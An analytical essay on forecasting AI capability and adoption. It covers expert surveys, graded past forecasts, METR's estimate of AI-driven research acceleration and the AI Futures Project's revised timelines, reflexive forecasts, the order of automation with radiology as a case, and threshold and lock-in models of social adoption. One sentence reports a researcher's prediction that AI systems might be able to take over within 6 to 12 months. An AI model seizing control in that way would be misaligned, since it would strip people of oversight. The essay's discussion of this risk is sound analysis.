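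The forecasts also change quickly. In the year since the previous survey, the median date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. An estimate that can shift by half a century within a year is a poor basis for planning, though the direction of the shift may still be informative. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates.

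### What forecasters expect of adoption

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asks about adoption directly in its monthly survey, LEAP. The respondents are computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1 percent in November 2024. The panel also expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 percent in late 2024, which would require their share to double about once a year.

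The median expert forecast for work hours is less dramatic than it looks because it stays close to the present trend. The share grew by about a third a year between November 2024 and May 2026, and at that rate it would reach 18 percent around the start of 2030. The forecast therefore extrapolates from the early part of a curve, and the two imaginary technologies show how little one can infer about later years from such a trend.

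The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of the panel predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 50 percent of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter predicted 10 percent.

Question wording also led to a misreported forecast. The panel's first report said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would put the chance of rapid progress at zero, but would still answer 25 percent to the institute's question if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the text after readers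 objected, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, but the original version had already spread.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and he himself had expected (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic. The table sets some of his cases beside two from the *AI 2027* scenario.

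| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | November 2026, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
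| Most LEAP forecasters | AI assists 4% of American work by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion a year |
| *AI 2027* | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

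Todd traces his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores, which follow S-curves. Near the bottom of an S-curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, but people tend to expect the next gain to be two points again.

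Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier contest, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's 2025 review covered four AI questions, three about standard tests and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and subject experts 24.6 percent. The two groups had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal performance at the olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 and 8.6 percent, respectively. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025.

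Superforecasters have since changed their approach. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, they expected AI to first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030 and the public in 2037. Even so, all three groups expected that at the end of 2026, the longest task AI could complete at that success rate would take a person between three and four hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

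Other forecasts came far too early. In 2016 John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Three years after his deadline, they provided only 0.27 percent of all American ride-hailing trips, the figure LEAP started from. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, and it had none. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists also came far too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong, including predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site collects the most prominent predictions, which are not a fair sample, and several of the four may just have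 been early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

People have mostly underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and overestimated how soon it would take over whole jobs. A car that can handle 99 percent of journeys still needs a driver, for example, and the remaining 1 percent took years. But cautious forecasters also underestimated AI's use at work and its revenue. They have been right so far about the largest effects. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no big change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

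I would be wrong, though, to read a permanent bias into 18 months, most of which fell within a single period of accelerating progress.

Sarma and colleagues add that the field has very few forecasts with known outcomes to learn from, and that leading tests often stop being useful within two years because AI systems reach the top score.

### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*, is the best-known forecaster of fast change. Its forecasts moved both earlier and later before they changed sharply. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable quantities were progressing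 at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they raised that figure to 75 percent in July.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

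Three months later they changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company for this assessment. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

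All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027, and no earlier than that year, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They arrived at the 2027 date in several ways.

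| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgment about which experiments to run, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that AI developers' staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's own graph of how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general capability on software research | July or December 2027 |
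| Keep only those runs of the group's older model that match METR's 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a slower pace in May |

The agreement among the five methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. METR's report, which influenced the update most, covers only Anthropic, and another row uses a graph that Anthropic published. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff reports of productivity may be too generous. Outsiders also cannot properly check the central estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

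Others read the report in the same way. AP (2026) described Anthropic as developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if this acceleration causes further acceleration, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The most useful objection comes from Tadepalli (2026), who had first endorsed METR's findings. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* argues that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. To become superhuman at medicine or law, an AI may need data that nobody can collect quickly, and METR did not study that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. If so, progress would depend on the supply of chips, and AI researchers could not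 speed it up by themselves.

Earlier in 2026, most forecasters thought this kind of acceleration was unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting specialists put the chance at 20 percent and superforecasters at 8 percent. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at a single company falls short of that scenario, which requires a threefold speed-up lasting two years, but it makes 8 percent look low.

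Even if the AI Futures Project turns out to be right, its dates are for capability and not for adoption.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts, because investors, governments and frightened citizens act on it. This feedback, called reflexivity, can make the forecast come true or make it fail.

A made-up example shows how much difference it can make. Suppose that an AI milestone would arrive in 2036 if everyone expected it in 2040, and that each year by which people bring their expectations forward attracts enough investment to bring the milestone forward by six months. If *F* is the date that people believe and *T* is the date on which the milestone arrives, then:

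*T* = 2036 − ½ × (2040 − *F*)

If a forecaster correctly works out that the milestone will arrive in 2036 and convinces everyone, the forecast becomes wrong, because the extra investment this attracts brings the milestone forward to 2034. Announcing 2034 would bring it forward to 2033. The only forecast that comes true once people believe it is 2032. Now suppose that early forecasts alarm people instead, and that for every year earlier people expect the milestone, regulation delays it by six months. The only forecast that comes true is then 2037. The technology is the same in both cases, so the five-year difference comes entirely from how people react.

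Forecasts about AI can change the timing they predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines, because the prize would be so great. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this argument from Vinge to the present and conclude that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to race for it. Something similar happens inside ordinary firms. When the technology chief told his engineers that AI should double their output within a year, his forecast was also an order, and it came true partly because he had the authority to push for it.

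Fear works in the other direction, by prompting calls to regulate or pause AI. In May 2023, prominent researchers signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General proposed measures towards global governance of AI, which he presented as a response. Lifland and colleagues use their own forecast to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause after predicting that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months.

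Forecasts can influence the events they predict, which makes them harder to score as well as harder to make. Lifland and colleagues' date for a superhuman researcher applies only if nobody deliberately slows development. If governments impose a pause in early 2027 and no such researcher appears, it would be unclear whether the forecast was wrong about the technology or was right and helped persuade governments to pause. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each of several policies. These are more useful to a government, but only the forecast for the policy it adopts can be checked against what happens.

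Nobody has good estimates of how strongly forecasts affect investment or regulation. Without those estimates, a forecaster has to predict public reaction as well as the technology, and that reaction may shift suddenly from acceptance to rejection.

### A dispute about facts or about history?

Fisher and Severini think that better technical evidence would not end the argument about transformative AI. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", a more varied group who doubt that it can or will do so. They think the two groups disagree on three questions that expertise in today's models does not settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run.

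The third question bears directly on S-curves. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off but argues that a new one then takes over and climbs more steeply, so overall progress keeps accelerating. The opposing view is that a run of steep curves is a fortunate period that may end. Data on the current curve can't show which view is right. The historian Henry Adams reasoned much as Kurzweil does in 1909, when he used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

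Some evidence supports Fisher and Severini. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and his own worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed".

But facts have changed people's forecasts more than the theory would suggest. A single technical assessment changed the AI Futures Project's dates within days, and Mowshowitz lists others who revised theirs, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. These people were already inclined to take transformative AI seriously, so their revisions are weak evidence of how committed sceptics would respond. Mathematics provides a cleaner case. In LEAP's first results, the most optimistic quarter of experts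 gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent. In November 2026, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, settled this question, which had seemed to reflect a deep difference in outlook.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Anthropic, compared American adults with the company's own staff to test whether people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow. Among staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of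 their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to roughly agree on how AI would affect employment and to disagree mainly about how capable it will become.

This counts against Fisher and Severini, though not decisively. A belief about what AI will do in 2030 is itself a prediction, and may depend on whether someone expects the present curve to continue. The survey also compares the public with employees of an AI company, and neither group represents the scholars who doubt transformation well.

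Their claim is strongest when applied to how soon AI will be used, rather than how soon it will be capable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of delay partly because electrification took decades, and their opponents reply that software needs no new factories. Each side is choosing which part of the past to treat as a guide. But some historical comparisons fit the present better than others, and electrification would fit less well if the delay between capability and effect were shrinking.

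## Why is the order of changes hard to forecast?

Forecasters have misjudged the order of changes as well as their dates. Getting the order right would be enough for many purposes, even if every date were wrong. A government that knew AI would change accountancy before nursing could plan retraining without knowing the year.

The best place to check is a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, a forerunner of the AI Impacts survey. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report asking groups of these researchers when AI would manage each of 32 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, even if the laboratory chose not to. The table gives the year by which the researchers expected a 50% chance of feasibility for eight of the tasks. The verdicts for February 2023 come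 from Levermore (2023), who scored all 32 predictions.

| Task | Predicted year | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023, unclear since |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Feasible by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by February 2023, unclear since |
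| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Feasible by February 2023 |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2024 | Feasible by February 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not by February 2023, unclear since |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Passed in all but name, with olympiad gold in July 2025 and unsolved research problems in 2026 |
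| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Proofs of that standard in 2026, mostly of statements that people had proposed |

The forecasts were close on the number of tasks that would be feasible. Levermore estimates that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by February 2023, and judges that ten were. Alexander joked in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts surveyed.

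They were less accurate about which ten tasks AI would manage. They had given eight tasks at least even odds of being achieved by then, and AI managed four of them. It also managed six of the other 24. The four it missed were three video-game challenges and the laundry task. The six unexpected successes mostly involved language and code, such as transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions.

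Levermore measured the experts' accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea which areas would move fastest. But suppose a forecaster knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would come true, and gave every task the same 31 percent chance. That forecaster's score would be:

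(10/32) × (22/32) ≈ 0.21

This is no worse than the experts' score. Levermore's method rounds the experts' probabilities down, which worsens their score somewhat, so they may have known more about the order than the comparison suggests. The verdicts also depend partly on judgment. *Atari early* judged that AI could probably beat professional testers at all Atari games, while Levermore said it could not, and in the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* a reader's sources changed the scorer's mind about StarCraft.

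The largest errors became clear only after 2023. The researchers had expected AI to succeed at the Putnam contest 31 years after Angry Birds. They had also expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, shop assistants by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, but AI researchers only between 2096 and 2140, depending on where the respondent had studied. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. If that is right, machines could become able to replace truck drivers and AI researchers at about the same time, rather than about 70 years or more apart. The researchers may have put their own job so late because they knew its difficulties in detail but knew those of truck driving only from outside.

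### Why ability is uneven

In machines, the ability to win the Putnam mathematics competition is largely unrelated to the ability to fold a shirt. People tend to think the competition is harder and expect machines to master it later, because a student who can win it can also fold a shirt. The roboticist Hans Moravec remarked in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

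Progress also depends heavily on whether a computer can check the work. To train a model on mathematics or code, developers let it attempt a problem many times, run a program that checks each answer, and adjust the model to make successful approaches more likely. No person has to read the attempts, so the model can make millions of them. A robot learning to fold shirts needs real shirts, or simulated ones that don't crumple quite like cloth, and someone has to decide whether the result is neat. Automatic checking also helps after training, because a user can run a hundred attempts and keep one that passes.

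This kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because it learns little from failed proofs. Computers could already check proofs in 2016, yet the experts still forecast that AI would take until 2059 to do mathematical research. Ability in a checkable field may therefore seem to appear suddenly, after years in which forecasters saw almost no sign of it.

### Mathematics in 2026

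In mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI. By December 2026, AI had helped to settle almost a third of the best-known open problems in the subject. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 were settled in six months. That was more than the total from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

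| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Share of the group resolved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 32% |

When problems are ranked by how often papers mention them, the share AI has solved hardly depends on rank, so the natural guess that it would solve obscure problems first and famous ones last was wrong. The top ten had the highest share solved, though Binder thinks luck or extra effort may explain that. Mentions are a rough measure of importance and a poor guide to difficulty, but a problem with thousands of mentions is at least one that many people have failed to solve.

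Patterns in AI's mathematical successes that looked solid in the summer had disappeared by the autumn. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described AI's greatest mathematical successes as answers to questions from Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who left hundreds of them, and mathematicians were asking what set his problems apart. Others speculated that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a conjecture. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. Binder finds that explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of AI's results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of what people had resolved over the previous decade.

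Controlled testing gave little warning of OpenAI's October release. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best model solved 3 percent and the others solved none. They point out that announced successes are hard to interpret because companies seldom say how many problems they tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems for the October release, so it got results on about 9 percent, and some of those were only special cases. The two rates don't look drastically different, but with 4,000 problems to try, even a low rate produces hundreds of results, and nobody could have said beforehand which problems they would come from.

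The results surprised mathematicians themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had thought one of the October results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his, replacing one geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions to two problems he considered as far apart as problems can be. His sense of the distance between them came from how people divide up the subject, which was evidently a poor guide to where the model would use the same method.

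### Why use follows a different order

The new mathematical results have not yet changed how anyone outside mathematics works. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of the results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. Meanwhile, millions of offices use AI for much less impressive tasks, such as drafting emails.

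One reason is that a job usually moves at the speed of its slowest part. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour. AI makes nine of them instant, and the tenth still takes a person an hour. The job now takes one hour instead of ten, so it runs ten times faster. Better AI for the nine steps cannot improve on that. In general, if AI cuts a share *p* of the original time to nothing:

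speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*)

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, describes how the steps that haven't been automated limit the speed of a whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps of equal length, and automating a step reduces its time to almost nothing. Automating five steps makes the job twice as fast, and automating eight makes it five times as fast. Once all ten are automated, no manual step limits the speed. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few steps.

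This makes the order of change hard to forecast from what AI can do now. For example, AI might be able to do 95 percent of one occupation and stay there, while in another it goes from 60 percent this year to 100 percent next year. This year the first occupation would run 20 times faster and the second only two and a half times, so ranking them by present ability would correctly put the first ahead. A year later the second would need no people, while the first would still need a person for every job. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes a related point in its review of the economics literature, which is that measures of how much of a job AI could do describe a technical possibility and do not predict adoption or job losses.

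The calculation assumes that the tenth step has to stay, but a firm can sometimes drop it, as the software company did when it let AI take over much of its code review. A step that exists only because of a rule can disappear on the day the rule changes, and no test of AI ability would help forecast that.

### Radiology, ten years on

In 2016, Hinton advised against training radiologists and expected AI to do the job better within five to ten years, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Those ten years have passed, and the same report cites an official projection that American radiology employment will grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

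The bottleneck formula explains much of this. Hospital radiologists spend 36 percent of their time reading images. If AI made that reading instant, the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.36), so each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as much work. Demand could easily absorb that. According to Works in Progress, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one in Vancouver became 27 percent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans, and the hospital laid nobody off. From 2000 to 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 percent.

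A reader of that article objected that the 36 percent describes hospital staff in 2012, while many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images. This is a good objection because the same formula allows a tenfold speed-up for someone who reads scans 90 percent of the time, and demand would be much less likely to grow enough to match it.

The tools have not yet reliably delivered even the smaller gain. Some now draft preliminary interpretations, according to Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026). But Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to track down every finding and decide whether it is real. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026)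 found in May that the tools needed too much oversight to relieve heavy workloads.

Hospitals are buying them anyway, because they cannot find enough radiologists. They want extra capacity and are not trying to replace radiologists, according to a market report by the data company MedScout, summarised in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026). The San Francisco Bay Area is also short of 600 imaging technicians, who position patients and run the scanners (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*), and software that reads scans faster does not help patients who are still waiting to be scanned.

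This may be about to change. Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices, which claim to make radiologists more efficient. If these practices have rebuilt the work around the software, they resemble the factories that were redesigned for electric power.

### What can be predicted about order

People are more likely to adopt AI early when a computer can check the output, mistakes rarely end in court, the work involves little handling of physical things, and they can decide for themselves whether to use it. Programming meets all four conditions, and programmers adopted AI early. Medical secretaries, who need permission to use it, have lagged. Physical tasks such as doing laundry and building with LEGO were late even to become technically possible.

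All four predictors have failed in some cases. Video games keep score automatically, carry little legal risk and involve no physical work, yet AI mastered them later than experts expected. The most likely reason is that the big laboratories turned to language instead, and it is hard to predict from a task's features whether laboratories will work on it. Laundry workers have highly physical jobs but are among the unexpectedly heavy users of AI, presumably for tasks other than the physical work.

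How easily work can be checked is also a weaker guide to what gets automated first than it seems. No program can settle whether a joke is harassment, but Works in Progress reports that machines make 94 percent of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram. The volume is enormous, and a wrong decision usually does the company little harm. Security is hard to check even in code, which otherwise seems easy to check. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, argues that the harder flaws depend on what a program is for and who should be allowed to do what, which no written specification captures completely. Mathematics has a milder version of the same problem. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement is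 the one mathematicians meant.

Freedom to choose a tool matters less when someone else pays for it. MedScout found that reimbursement determines which imaging tools spread widely, as Medicare's $7 payment did for mammogram software. A forecaster who studied only the software would have missed the effect of that payment.

Liability can also shift from the users of an AI tool to its maker. IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few that American regulators allow to work without a doctor reading the image. Malpractice insurers generally refuse to cover such tools, so its maker promises to compensate clinics for the program's errors if they follow the conditions on its label. That contract removed an obstacle that better accuracy alone would not have. Other companies could copy it at any time, and a field that looked certain to change late would then change earlier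 without any advance in AI.

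## How does a society come to embrace or reject a technology?

The maker of IDx-DR removed a legal obstacle by writing a contract, but a company cannot secure public acceptance that way. People judge a new technology partly by how others react to it. A society can therefore turn towards or against a technology while hardly anyone's own opinion changes, and even a forecaster who knew what each person thought might not be able to predict the direction.

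### One person in a hundred

The standard explanation is based on thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses the example of a crowd that might riot, where a person's threshold is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. The model is meant to cover many yes-or-no choices, including whether to adopt an innovation.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins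 and the riot ends there. Although the two crowds are almost identical, a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as peaceful apart from one vandal.

The general rule is:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

Here *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by step *t*, and *F*(*r*) is the share whose threshold is *r* or lower. The process stops when the two are equal.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. No more than about six people riot if the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is slightly higher. A wider spread means more people have the low thresholds that start a riot. The average stays at 25, so a poll that reported only people's average willingness to act would show no difference between the two crowds.

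Who turns up also depends on chance. Suppose that in a large city 1 percent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of those crowds contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14 percent contain one person willing to start and nobody willing to join a single rioter. So about half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, although they all come from the same population.

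Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, objected that real people do not follow their thresholds so exactly. They replaced the sharp cut-off with a probability of joining:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

*T* is a person's threshold, *L* is the percentage of the crowd already active, and *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko used, a person with threshold 2 who sees one rioter has a 45 percent chance of joining at each step. Somebody is likely to fill the gap soon, so the missing person matters much less. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of individual randomness removed most of the unpredictability in the group. Real societies are therefore probably less sensitive to such small changes than the crowd in Granovetter's square. But the average opinion is still a poor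 guide to the outcome, as Macy and Evtushenko agree.

### Opinions that people hide

Thresholds are even harder to observe when people conceal their views. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) tries to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged him very secure. As late as spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, was telling close associates that the Shah would survive.

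In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards of belonging to the popular side against the discomfort of misrepresenting their own views. Let *x* be a person's private leaning, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and let *S* be the share of public support that they expect the opposition to have. They openly side with the opposition when:

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

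*F* is the reward for siding with the opposition, and *f* is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows with the size of that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. While the opposition looks tiny, even people who hate the government keep quiet. If a minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger, the angriest people speak up, which makes the opposition bigger still and draws in people who were less angry.

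Kuran's theory explains surprises better than it predicts them. Once a government has fallen, so many grievances come into the open that its fall looks inevitable, and Kuran warned that a writer could fit these grievances to almost any theory. Anonymous surveys may help with prediction, since he defined a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot.

People have reasons to hide their views about AI too. Coinbase dismissed employees for refusing to adopt AI tools, so an engineer there would have been unwise to complain about the tools. In a profession where most people look down on AI, some may hide that they use it. Both enthusiasm for AI and hostility to it could therefore be weaker than they appear.

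### How early luck can last

The economist Brian Arthur studied how people choose between competing technologies when each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers are divided at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else has good reason to join it, even if the other side would have been better.

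In a made-up example of his model, half of all buyers prefer technology A by 10 points, half prefer B by 10 points, and every new user adds 2 points to the value of the technology they choose. Buyers arrive in random order. At first they all follow their own taste, so the lead shifts back and forth at random. But when B is six users ahead, its lead is worth 12 points, which outweighs the 10-point preference for A. From then on, everyone chooses B. On average, one technology or the other gains such a lead after 36 buyers.

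Arthur concluded in the published version of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that the winning technology need not be the more efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. This result depends on how much popularity adds to a technology's value for buyers. If it never added more than 10 points in the example, both technologies would keep their natural buyers.

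Lock-in is most relevant to which AI products and standards will win. It is less useful for predicting whether a society will accept AI at all, because a technology can have a secure lead over its competitors and still be banned.

### Forty-eight songs and eight histories

Experimenters can run several small histories side by side to see whether a different winner was possible, which historians can't do with the past. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of whom came from a site for teenagers and young adults. They could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free.

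The researchers ran two successive experiments, with about 7,000 people in each. They randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. The rest went into eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and zero downloads. In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the site ranked them by popularity.

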